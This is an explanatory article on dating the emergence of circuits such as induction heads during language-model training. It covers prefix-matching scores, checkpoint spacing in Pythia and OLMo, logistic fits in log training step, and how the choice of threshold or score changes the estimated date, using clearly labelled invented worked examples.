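# Estimating when a capability or circuit appears during training: logistic fits, checkpoint spacing and tests of order

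## What an emergence curve records

An emergence curve plots how strongly a neural network shows some mechanism or capability against how much training the network has had. Researchers draw these curves mostly for language models. They save copies of a model while it trains, run the same test on each copy, and use the plotted results to estimate when the mechanism or capability appeared. The estimate depends on the test and on when they saved the copies.

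### Steps, tokens and checkpoints

A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Each training step runs the model on a batch of text sequences, computes the loss (a penalty that grows as the model gives the true next token a lower probability) and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training progress can therefore be measured in steps or in tokens, and the number of tokens in a batch converts between them. Two models with different batch sizes can have trained for the same number of steps but on different numbers of tokens, or the reverse.

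A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at a given step. The checkpoint grid is the set of steps at which checkpoints exist, or the often much smaller set at which researchers measured them. A random seed is the number that fixes the pseudo-random choices in training, such as the starting weights and usually the order of the text. A run is one complete training of one model from one seed.

### Induction heads and the prefix-matching score

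Most models in this literature are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that position and the earlier ones, then carries information from the heavily weighted positions to the current one. A circuit is a group of these components that together perform an identifiable computation.

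The standard example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a letter mentions "Marta Kowalska" and "Marta" appears again a page later, an induction head raises the probability of "Kowalska". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines the induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where ordinary word associations don't help. The head must attend to the token that came after the earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and make the model more likely to output that token (copying). An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this because it takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head writes into each position which token preceded it, and the induction head then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one.

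The prefix-matching score puts a number on the attention half of that definition. Write out *n* random tokens twice in a row, and average, over the second copy, the attention weight that a head places where an induction head should place it. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give the formula, here in slightly different notation:

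$$\text{PS}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha_h(i,\; i-n+1)$$

Here α_h(*i*, *j*) is the attention weight of head *h* from position *i* to position *j*. For example, with *n* = 4 and the tokens K R T B K R T B, the second R is at position 6 and the first is at position 2, so the term for *i* = 6 is the weight on the T at position 3. The score runs from 0 to 1. Aoyama and colleagues use 50 random tokens, or fewer for models whose context is shorter than 100 tokens. Olsson and colleagues repeat a sequence of 25 tokens four times and average over ten such examples. Three heads that they examined closely in a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94.

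A head with a high prefix-matching score does not necessarily copy. In their larger models, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but have a negative copying score, so they are not induction heads.

### Three curves from the same scores

A model with 24 layers of 16 heads yields 384 scores at every checkpoint, too many to give a single emergence date. Researchers therefore reduce them to one value per checkpoint, which can be the best head's score, the number of heads above a threshold, or whether the mechanism is present.

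In an invented example, 20 of a model's heads eventually score above a threshold of 0.4. The number of heads above the threshold follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve that reaches its midpoint of 10 heads at step 1,200 and has a slope of 4 per unit of natural-log step. Counts are rounded to whole heads, and the best-head scores are also invented.

| Step | Best head's score | Heads above 0.4 | At least one head above 0.4? |
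| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 0.08 | 0 | no |
| 512 | 0.43 | 1 | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 7 | yes |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 18 | yes |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 20 | yes |

The yes/no curve reaches its final value by step 512, when only one of the 20 heads has qualified. The best head's score has completed most of its rise by step 1,000, and the count of qualifying heads passes its halfway mark only after that. All three curves come from the same model and the same scores.

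Real count curves are messier. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) follows retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a long text, through 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model family from the research institute Ai2. The count stays near 100 for the first 2,014 billion tokens and then climbs to a plateau of 300 to 449. So the lower plateau need not be zero and the upper one need not be flat. (There is only one run behind this curve.)

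A count also leaves out which heads qualify, so it can stay level while many heads drop out and others replace them. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, screened every head of three models with about a billion active parameters at successive checkpoints. Of all the heads that were induction heads either when the circuit first formed or in the finished model, only 29 to 33 percent were induction heads at both points. Some early heads had dropped out and others had joined late.

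All three curves describe parts of the model. To measure whether the whole model can do the task, Aoyama and colleagues checked how often its top guess was the correct repeated token. In a sample model with 125 million parameters, this accuracy jumped slightly after the best head's score did. They explain the lag by noting that accuracy doesn't increase when the correct token moves from last place to second in the model's ranking.

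### The induction window

Much of the later work on dating circuits builds on observations that Olsson and colleagues made in 2022. They scored heads in 34 transformers over the course of training, one run per model, and compared the scores with in-context learning, a model's ability to predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. They measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed abruptly in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. In the small models, which they trained specially for the study, the window was about 1 to 3 billion tokens. One-layer models developed no induction heads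 and little in-context learning.

The evidence that the two rises coincide is stronger for the small models, which have 200 snapshots about 50 million tokens apart, some 40 of them inside the window. The larger models, which run up to 13 billion parameters, have 14 or 15 snapshots, with the step number doubling from one to the next. Where the batch size stayed constant, neighbouring snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one of the three lies between 2.5 and 5 billion. Olsson and colleagues say that co-occurrence on 15 points is weaker evidence. The 34 models are not 34 independent trials, since all models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. The small models did show the same pattern on a second dataset made up only of books, which suggests that the pattern is not a quirk of one text.

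"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" supports its case with interventions as well as timing. Changing the attention mechanism so that a single layer could form induction heads made the jump in in-context learning appear in one-layer models and come earlier in deeper ones. Knocking out induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of the in-context learning. The paper has no knock-out results for large models, where the evidence is mostly correlational.

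### The public checkpoint grids

Researchers who don't train their own models have to use the checkpoints that developers publish to estimate when a mechanism appears. They usually use *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a family of models built for this kind of research. It has eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same text in the same order, and a second set of eight trained on a version of that text with near-duplicates removed. Each model has 154 checkpoints, at step 0, at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000.

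Every Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so

$$\text{tokens} = 2{,}097{,}152 \times \text{step}$$

Step 512 comes to about 1.07 billion tokens, step 1,000 to 2.1 billion and step 143,000 to 300 billion. The invented midpoint at step 1,200 would be 2.5 billion tokens on this clock. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would run from about step 1,190 to step 2,380, and the only published checkpoint inside it is step 2,000. (Anyone checking these figures against Xu's table should know that its token counts for steps 8 and 64 are half of what the batch size implies.)

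Researchers seldom measure every checkpoint in the grid. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 Pythia checkpoints, with none between steps 1,000 and 3,000 or between 3,000 and 13,000. Xu measures at step 512 and next at step 3,000. Between those steps, the invented model's count rises from 1 head to 20.

The original release has one run per size and dataset. Nine additional seeds are now available for each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used these seeds in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, along with 18 models of their own. Those 18 models comprise six seeds for each of three architectures, with 73 checkpoints per model.

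Checkpoints for other model families start later. In Xu's comparison, the earliest published checkpoint is at step 1,000 for OLMo 1B and step 5,000 for OLMoE, a related model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes checkpoints about every 4 billion tokens for OLMo-3-7B and about every 210 billion for Apertus-8B.

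| Model | Tokens at the first checkpoint after step 0 | Tokens at the end | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia (all sizes) | 2.1 million | 300 billion | Biderman and colleagues |
| OLMo 1B (0724) | 2 billion | 3.0 trillion | Xu |
| OLMo-3-7B | 4.2 billion | 6.1 trillion | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 5.1 trillion | Xu |
| Apertus-8B | 210 billion | 15 trillion | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |

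Even a large set of checkpoints can miss the earliest part of training. Ai2 publishes 267 checkpoints for OLMo-2 1B, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a separate early-training release of that model, with 37 checkpoints from step 0 to step 36,000. This release includes the untrained model, but the next checkpoint is at step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens.

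Aoyama and colleagues judged Pythia the only available model family with checkpoints early enough to study how induction heads form. They put OLMo's first checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, probably after the heads had formed. For their main experiments they trained their own models, with 30 checkpoints starting at 250,000 tokens. Xu, however, dates the induction circuit in OLMo 1B to 23 billion tokens, although the panel includes checkpoints at 2 and 10 billion. Either the heads formed later in that model, or Xu's criterion (attention on the right token at least 50 times a baseline) is harder to meet than the start of a rise in the prefix-matching score. Xu's date for OLMoE is 20 billion tokens, but that is the first available checkpoint, so the circuit may have formed earlier.

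### Why researchers want a single date

A whole curve holds more information than one number, but some questions, such as whether larger models acquire a mechanism earlier, require one number per model. Aoyama and colleagues dated emergence by the first bend in a piecewise-linear fit, then regressed that date on batch size, context length (the number of tokens per sequence) and model size. Model size was the only predictor without a significant effect. With Pythia's batch size and context length, their formula gives a start near step 390 for every model size, before the first of the checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart.

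Emergence dates can also show which mechanism appeared first. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tracks two behaviours in OLMo-2: copying a label that recurs in the prompt, and withholding a label when none recurs. The 1-billion-parameter model already copies at the first checkpoint measured, 21 billion tokens in, and begins to withhold somewhere between 315 and 839 billion, so copying came first. The 7-billion-parameter model already shows both behaviours at its first checkpoint, 42 billion tokens in, so the checkpoints can't show which came first.

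Emergence dates can also help test whether a circuit produces a behaviour, as with induction heads and in-context learning. If it does, the behaviour should not appear well before the circuit, and a change to training that moves one date should move the other. Neither prediction can be tested on the finished model alone. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also suggest that developers could monitor a measure of an unwanted capability at successive checkpoints. Developers would set an acceptable range beforehand, and change the training data or return to an earlier checkpoint if the measure left that range. Barez, Wu and colleagues know of no published system that does all of this at scale.

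## The logistic curve in log training step

To turn an emergence curve into a date, researchers can fit a smooth S-shaped function to the measured points and take its midpoint. A common choice is the logistic function of the logarithm of the training step, which can be written without any logarithms:

$$y(t) = A + \frac{L - A}{1 + (t_{50}/t)^{k}}$$

Here *y*(*t*) is the expected score or count at step *t*, *A* is the lower plateau, *L* is the upper plateau, *t*₅₀ is the midpoint and *k* is the slope.

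### What the parameters mean

At *t* = *t*₅₀ the ratio in the denominator is 1, so the curve is halfway between *A* and *L*. Long before the midpoint the ratio is very large and *y* stays near *A*, while long after it the ratio is close to zero and *y* stays near *L*. If *L* is lower than *A*, the formula describes a fall, as in a loss curve.

The logarithm appears when the power is written as an exponential, (*t*₅₀/*t*)^*k* = exp(−*k*(ln *t* − ln *t*₅₀)). The formula then becomes

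$$y(t) = A + (L-A)\,\sigma\big(k(\ln t - \ln t_{50})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and σ is the ordinary logistic function. The curve is therefore symmetric about its midpoint on a logarithmic axis. On a plain axis the second half of the rise takes more steps than the first.

The slope is easier to grasp as a width. The curve has completed 10 percent of its rise when 1 + (*t*₅₀/*t*)^*k* = 10, and 90 percent when the same expression equals 10/9. Solving for *t* gives

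$$t_{10} = t_{50}\cdot 9^{-1/k}, \qquad t_{90} = t_{50}\cdot 9^{1/k}, \qquad \frac{t_{90}}{t_{10}} = 81^{1/k}$$

So the width of the rise is a ratio of step counts that doesn't depend on the midpoint. With *k* = 1, the middle 80 percent of the rise takes an 81-fold increase in steps. With *k* = 2 it takes a 9-fold increase, and with *k* = 4 a 3-fold increase. Some researchers use base-10 instead of natural logarithms, which makes the slope 2.3 times larger for the same curve.

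Toxicologists and weed scientists have long fitted this curve to the effect of a dose, with dose in place of step. Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, describe log-logistic models as by far the most used in that field. It has also turned up in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards for correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit it to the share of maths problems that a model solves, with computing time on the horizontal axis. The letters differ, and *A* changes meaning:

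| Parameter | Formula above | Dose-response analysis | Reinforcement-learning curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower plateau | *A* | *c* | *R*₀ |
| Upper plateau | *L* | *d* | *A* |
| Midpoint | *t*₅₀ | *e* (or ED50) | *C*mid |
| Slope | *k* | −*b* | *B* |

Step 0 has no logarithm, which is mostly a problem for plotting. As *t* shrinks towards 0, the ratio grows without limit and *y* approaches *A*, so the formula still has a value at step 0. Ritz and colleagues built their software to use a dose of 0 unchanged, whereas most other dose-response programs first add a small number such as 0.01. The untrained checkpoint gives no direct information about the midpoint, but it helps to estimate *A* because it shows how many heads clear the threshold before training.

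### The invented example, point by point

The invented model has *A* = 0, *L* = 20 heads, *t*₅₀ = 1,200 and *k* = 4. The number of heads rises from 2 to 18 between step 693 and step 2,078, a factor of 3 in training step.

| Step | (1,200/*t*)⁴ | Expected heads | Rounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 483 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 512 | 30.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.07 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 2,000 | 0.130 | 17.7 | 18 |
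| 3,000 | 0.026 | 19.5 | 20 |

A researcher would see only the rounded counts. If the plateaus are known, two of those counts are enough to recover the midpoint by hand. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{y - A}{L - y} = k\,(\ln t - \ln t_{50})$$

which is a straight line in ln *t*. At step 1,000 the left side is ln(7/13) = −0.619, and at step 2,000 it is ln(18/2) = 2.197. The difference, 2.816, divided by ln 2 gives *k* = 4.06. The line crosses zero at ln 1,000 + 0.619/4.06, which is step 1,165.

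Rounding to whole heads moved the estimate by 35 steps. If the count at step 1,000 had been 6 instead of 7, the estimate would have been 1,213, so one head near the threshold shifts it by about 50 steps in this example. The straight-line shortcut also can't use the counts of 0 and 20, because their log odds are infinite. Ritz and colleagues use such a fit only to find starting values. Their software then searches for the best curve on the original scale, where it can use every point.

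### Fitting scores, counts and yes/no results

The criterion for the best fit depends on how the measurements scatter around the curve. For a continuous score, such as the best head's prefix-matching score, the usual method is least squares, which picks the parameters that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the points and the curve. Ritz and colleagues note that this is the maximum-likelihood answer (the parameters under which the observed data are most probable) if the errors follow a normal distribution. Unweighted least squares also treats the scatter as equally large at every step, which is doubtful for a score that hardly moves on the plateaus and may fluctuate during the rise.

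Counts call for other likelihoods. If *N* heads could qualify and *n*ⱼ of them do so at checkpoint *j*, a binomial model sets *p*(*t*) = *y*(*t*)/*N* and maximises

$$\sum_j \Big[\, n_j \ln p(t_j) + (N - n_j)\ln\big(1 - p(t_j)\big) \Big]$$

A Poisson model, whose variance equals its mean, suits a count with no natural ceiling, such as the number of distinct circuits an automated search finds. Fitting it means maximising the sum of *n*ⱼ ln *y*(*t*ⱼ) − *y*(*t*ⱼ). If the variance of the counts exceeds their mean, an overdispersed model such as the negative binomial has a parameter for the extra variance.

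The choice of *N* is less innocent than it looks. Suppose that the invented model has 384 heads. A researcher can take *N* = 384, or can follow only the 20 heads that qualify in the end. The expected curve is the same, but the models allow very different amounts of scatter, given here as standard deviations:

| Model for the count | At the midpoint (10 heads expected) | On the plateau (20 heads expected) |
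| --- | --- | --- |
| Binomial, *N* = 20 | 2.2 heads | 0 |
| Binomial, *N* = 384 | 3.1 heads | 4.4 heads |
| Poisson | 3.2 heads | 4.5 heads |
| Poisson with doubled variance | 4.5 heads | 6.3 heads |

With *N* = 20, the model predicts exactly 20 heads at a late checkpoint. With *N* = 384 or a Poisson model, counts of 20 at three late checkpoints in a row would be suspiciously steady. Neither description quite fits real heads. A head that qualifies tends to stay qualified, so successive counts vary less than independent draws would. But Xu found that many heads drop out and others replace them, which rules out a plateau with no scatter.

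All these likelihoods also assume that the responses are independent of each other, which Ritz and colleagues state as a limitation of their framework. Checkpoints of one run are not independent. Most of the 7 heads that qualify at step 1,000 are also among the 18 at step 2,000, so five counts give less information than five separate experiments would. One remedy is to count each head once, in the interval where it first qualifies. In the invented example, 1 head qualifies between steps 256 and 512, then 6, 11 and 2 in the following intervals. The data then resemble those of a germination trial, where an experimenter inspects the seeds at intervals and records the interval in which each one sprouted. Ritz and colleagues treat such event times as another kind of dose-response data. Heads may also form together because they depend on the same earlier component, which makes the counts more variable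 than a binomial model allows. A beta-binomial model accounts for this by letting *p* itself vary, but in 2015 it was still on the wish list for the R package and not yet available there.

For yes/no data the tool is logistic regression on ln *t*, with the plateaus fixed at 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{present at step } t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t_{50}/t)^k}$$

Standard software reports an intercept *a* and a slope *k*, and the midpoint is at step exp(−*a*/*k*). The fit works well when many runs or many test items each contribute a yes or no. If a single model goes from "no" at step 256 to "yes" at step 512 and stays there, the data are completely separated, so no finite slope fits best.

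Whichever likelihood is used, it helps to estimate ln *t*₅₀ and convert back afterwards, because the estimate of *t*₅₀ then cannot be negative. Ritz and colleagues recommend this for very small datasets, below about 15 to 20 observations, because the estimate is more likely to be roughly normally distributed on the log scale. Many emergence curves have no more points than that.

### When the upper plateau is unknown

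The hand calculation above assumed a plateau of *L* = 20 heads. The midpoint is where the curve reaches half the plateau, so an error in *L* shifts the estimated date. With the same counts of 7 and 18, a plateau of 19 heads gives a midpoint of 1,115, and a plateau of 22 gives 1,263. That range of about 150 steps is several times the rounding error. If training continues long after the rise, the late checkpoints determine *L* and mostly remove this error.

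It gets much worse if the observations stop during the rise. Suppose that the last checkpoint of the invented model is at step 1,000. Each of the following three curves passes through the expected counts at steps 512 and 1,000:

| Plateau *L* | Midpoint | Slope | Heads at step 256 | Heads at step 512 | Heads at step 1,000 | Heads at step 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1,200 | 4.0 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 17.7 |
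| 40 | 1,557 | 3.7 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 28.7 |
| 100 | 2,118 | 3.6 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 44.9 |

No count of whole heads up to step 1,000 could tell them apart. The reason is visible in the formula. When *t* is well below *t*₅₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and

$$y(t) \approx A + (L-A)\left(\frac{t}{t_{50}}\right)^{k}$$

The data then determine *k* and the combination (*L* − *A*)/*t*₅₀^*k*, but not *L* and *t*₅₀ separately, so a larger plateau with a later midpoint fits just as well.

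Reinforcement-learning researchers often face this problem because they want to predict the plateau before paying for the rest of the run. Khatri and colleagues found it hard to fit the plateau, midpoint and slope together, so they tried a grid of plateaus and midpoints, fitted only the slope at each grid point, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. On a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), a logistic fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a plateau of 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a plateau of 1.0, a perfect score. When the fits started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law's prediction fell to 0.74, while the logistic's stayed at 0.645.

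This is good evidence for the logistic in that setting, but under conditions that emergence studies rarely meet. The run had about 75 evaluation points for the fit. Khatri and colleagues also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the reward climbs almost in a straight line and some unstable recipes stall. A researcher who wants to date an early circuit can't leave out the beginning of training. The fit's midpoint grid has 100 evenly spaced values between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours, or about one every 400, which is adequate for predicting a plateau but rather coarse for dating a rise.

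*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports a similar check. It fits the same formula to the share of training problems that a model has solved so far, and the fitted plateau varied by 1.1 percent across refits that dropped the last 10 to 30 percent of the data or a random half of the points. This stability is reassuring, but as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show that the plateau is right, because nobody can observe the true one.

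Sometimes researchers can't tell whether there is a plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the logistic with a straight line in log compute, and both fit the observed part of training well. A straight line never levels off, so it has no midpoint. If a rise still fits a straight line at the last checkpoint, an accurate summary gives the count reached so far and the step at which the model reached it.

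### Word learning, and a midpoint before the first step

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2022) is an early example of using fitted curves to estimate when language models learn something. Chang and Bergen borrowed the idea from psychologists, who fit a logistic curve to the proportion of children who say a word at each age to find the age at which half of them do. They trained four models for a million steps each: GPT-2, BERT and two LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. They tested 611 words from a standard checklist of children's vocabulary at 208 checkpoints. They scored each word by its surprisal, −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct word, averaged over up to 512 places where the word occurs in held-out text. To smooth the results, they fitted a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve in log₁₀ step to each of the 2,444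 word-and-model combinations.

They did not use the midpoint of that curve as the date, and the word "for" in an LSTM shows why. A model guessing at random among its roughly 30,000 tokens has a surprisal of 14.9 bits, and the LSTM's best surprisal for "for" was 4.4 bits. Yet the fitted curve had its high plateau at 156,753.5 bits and its midpoint at −9.6 on the log₁₀ scale, less than a billionth of a step into training. "For" is so common that most of its learning curve matched only a small part of the fitted sigmoid, and the data did not constrain the sigmoid's upper plateau. The data covered the end of the learning curve but not its beginning, the opposite of an unfinished rise.

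Chang and Bergen dated a word's acquisition to the step where the fitted curve crosses a cutoff halfway between chance and the lowest surprisal the model reached. For the word "for" in the LSTM, this cutoff was about 9.7 bits. Fixing the high plateau at chance before fitting would also have addressed the problem, since researchers can calculate chance from the vocabulary size. The two methods agree when the sigmoid fits well, but the cutoff still gives a sensible date when the fitted plateaus are implausible.

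Chang and Bergen's main results concern which words are learned earlier, and these results depend little on the exact cutoff. All four models learned frequent words first. Log-frequency explained 91 to 94 percent of the variation in when the models learned words, compared with 1 percent in children. When Chang and Bergen moved the cutoff from 50 percent to other multiples of ten, nearly all the significant effects kept their direction.

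In the learning curves, the surprisal of many words first moved towards the value that their raw frequency would give, before the models began to use context. For a rare word such as "lollipop", this meant that surprisal rose above chance level before it fell. A logistic curve can only move in one direction, so it smooths away the initial rise.

### What justifies the shape?

A logistic curve fitted to a count of heads can be read as describing how the steps at which individual heads qualify are distributed. If each of *N* heads qualifies at its own step *T*ᵢ and never drops out, the count at step *t* is the number of heads with *T*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and the expected count is *N* times the cumulative distribution function of *T*ᵢ at *t*. When ln *T*ᵢ follows a logistic distribution with median ln *t*₅₀ and scale 1/*k*, this expected count is given by the formula above with *A* = 0 and *L* = *N*.

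The midpoint is then the median switching time. The slope measures how close together the heads switch, not how abruptly each one switches. In the invented example the standard deviation of ln *T*ᵢ is π/(*k*√3) = 0.45, so a typical head switches within a factor of about 1.6 of step 1,200. Even if each of the 20 heads switched instantly, the count would still take 1,400 steps to go from 2 to 18. The slope of a single head's score measures how gradually that head changes, so it would be a mistake to compare the two slopes as if both measured "suddenness".

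The curve can be read literally as cumulative arrivals for the share of problems solved so far in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, because a solved problem stays on the list. For heads, this reading is an idealisation. If some heads drop out, the count is arrivals minus departures, and its midpoint need not be the median arrival time.

The reading also doesn't explain why the switching times should be logistic in particular. Ritz and colleagues point out that a log-normal distribution gives a very similar curve. Five checkpoints could never distinguish the two. If the heads formed in two waves, the true curve would flatten in the middle, and a single logistic would put its midpoint near that flat stretch, where few heads switch. The logistic is a convenient summary with an easily interpreted midpoint, but a good fit is not evidence of a particular learning process.

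The largest test of the switching-time idea so far concerns tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, wanted to know why a model's average loss falls so smoothly. They recorded the loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation text throughout training, and fitted each token's loss with

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i (t - \tau_i))\big]$$

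where τᵢ is the midpoint of the drop, λᵢ its sharpness, Δᵢ its size and ℓᵢ^post the loss afterwards. The project took more than 110 training runs, with models from 290 million to 6 billion parameters. The main fits against training step come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training. Most of the other runs vary the amount of data or the size of the model, and put that quantity on the horizontal axis instead.

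The average of the fitted curves closely matched the measured loss. Tokens differed mainly in when their loss dropped. When Wang and colleagues aligned the drops at their midpoints, the drops had nearly the same shape. The midpoints had a long tail, with many early and progressively fewer later. Loss dropped first on ordinary web text, books and papers, and last on code. In a stricter check, they replaced each token's own drop with a shared average drop, placed at that token's midpoint, and compared the resulting rate of learning with the real one. In a model with 19 million parameters, *R*² was between 0.955 and 0.988 across four combinations of data and tokenizer. So a smooth total can consist of many local drops, as the switching-time reading requires.

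This doesn't establish that any single token's loss follows a logistic curve, because errors in individual fits can cancel in an average over many tokens. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid to extract the main drop from noisy data, not to claim exact logistic dynamics. Their fits even allow a token's loss to rise, since models sometimes forget. An intervention gives better evidence that the midpoints capture something real. The researchers gave more weight to training samples in which many tokens had midpoints between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then continued training from step 2,000, and validation loss fell 11 percent faster than with the original mix.

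### Log step is a convention

The token fits use the plain step *t*, where the formula for heads uses ln *t*. The difference matters for the slope. Near its midpoint a plain-step logistic with sharpness λ looks like a log-step logistic with

$$k = \lambda\, t_{50}$$

In the invented example, λ is 4/1,200, or 1/300 per step. A mechanism with the same λ and a midpoint at step 12,000 would have *k* = 40, and its 10-to-90 width would be a factor of 1.12 instead of 3. Its rise would look ten times as sudden on a log axis but take about the same number of steps.

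Whether the plain step or the log step is the more natural axis is partly an empirical question. In a synthetic arithmetic task, Wang and colleagues found no strong trend in λ with τ, so late drops took about as many steps as early ones. That favours the plain step for a single token's curve. For a total over many tokens, the long tail of midpoints favours the log step, because the share still to switch late in training falls off as a power of *t* under the log-step formula but exponentially under a plain-step logistic. So the log step may suit counts better than it suits individual scores, though evidence from huge numbers of tokens may well not apply to 20 attention heads.

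The choice between log and plain steps affects the midpoint less, as long as checkpoints bracket it closely. With plain steps, the hand calculation from the counts of 7 and 18 gives a midpoint of 1,220 instead of 1,165.

The log axis is also practical. Xu found that induction circuits and the heads that feed them form within the first 0.3 to 2.1 percent of training, which takes up very little of a linear axis. Xu therefore measured ten roughly log-spaced checkpoints per model. Aoyama and colleagues saved checkpoints every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million and every 100 million after that. The log axis also makes the slope independent of units. If the batch size is constant, converting steps to tokens multiplies every *t* by the same number, which shifts ln *t*₅₀ but does not change *k*. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* accordingly reports the same qualitative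 pattern whether the axis shows optimizer steps or GPU-hours.

Learning-rate warm-up can make the curve steeper against log step. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and developers usually raise it from near zero to its peak over the first part of training. If it rises linearly over *W* steps, then by step *t* of warm-up the model has had the equivalent of *t*²/(2*W*) steps at the peak rate, so doubling the step number quadruples that total. A mechanism whose curve has slope 2 against the log of accumulated learning rate would therefore have slope 4 against log step during warm-up, and close to 2 long afterwards.

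The midpoint moves as well. Suppose that the invented model warms up over 2,000 steps. At step 1,200 it has had the equivalent of 360 full-rate steps. With a warm-up of 4,000 steps it would reach the same total only at step 1,697, so a researcher comparing the two runs by step would conclude that the second learned the mechanism 40 percent later. (Accumulated learning rate is only one candidate for a better clock, and there is no guarantee that circuits keep time by it.)

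Real warm-ups are long enough for this to matter. Chang and Bergen's lasted 10,000 steps, which covers the first 28 of their 208 checkpoints. Wang and colleagues warmed up for 10 percent of the run, or about 30 billion tokens in their longest one, well past the 2.5 to 5 billion at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. One way to avoid the problem is to use only checkpoints after warm-up. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) did this in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, a study of how predictable weight changes are, using Pythia checkpoints from step 7,000 to step 129,000. That range would start too late for dating induction heads, which would already have formed.

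## How the score, the threshold and the definition of emergence change the date

A fitted midpoint marks one moment in a rise that can last thousands of steps. Two researchers with the same measurements can report different dates if one uses the start of the rise and the other its midpoint. They may also use different scores or count heads above different thresholds, in which case they are dating different curves.

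### Onset, midpoint and completion

The formulas for *t*₁₀ and *t*₉₀ extend to any fraction *p* of the rise:

$$t_p = t_{50}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/k}$$

For the invented model, this gives the following dates:

| Definition of "appeared" | Step |
| --- | --- |
| Expected count reaches 1 head | 575 |
| 10 percent of the rise (2 heads) | 693 |
| 5 heads | 912 |
| 50 percent of the rise (10 heads) | 1,200 |
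| 15 heads | 1,579 |
| 90 percent of the rise (18 heads) | 2,078 |
| 19 heads | 2,505 |

The last date is more than four times the first. "All 20 heads" has no date because the formula approaches 20 without reaching it. The rounded count does reach 20, at about step 3,000.

The midpoint is the easiest of these dates to estimate, because the curve is steepest there on the log axis. Miscounting by one head moves the midpoint by about 5 percent and the 10 percent date by about 14 percent. The 10 and 90 percent dates also depend on the slope. If the slope were 2 instead of 4, the midpoint would stay at 1,200 but the 10 percent date would fall to step 400 and the 90 percent date would rise to step 3,600. (Two mechanisms can even swap order when the threshold changes.)

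Defining emergence by a fixed number of heads can also lead to a different conclusion than defining it by a fixed share of the final number. Suppose a larger model ends up with 40 qualifying heads, on the same schedule as the invented model. Both models reach half their final count at step 1,200. But the larger model has five heads by step 738 and the smaller one only by step 912, so a researcher who waits for five heads would conclude that the larger model learned the mechanism earlier.

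### One improvement, several midpoints

The choice of score can matter even more. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the probability it gives to the correct next token rises from chance to 1 along the same curve, with midpoint 1,200 and slope 4. Suppose also that the most likely wrong token always gets 30 percent of the remaining probability.

| Score | Step at which it is halfway |
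| --- | --- |
| Loss on the correct token | 310 |
| Correct token is the top guess | 888 (a jump) |
| Probability of the correct token | 1,200 |
| Five such tokens in a row all correct | 1,932 |
| Ten such tokens in a row all correct | 2,318 |

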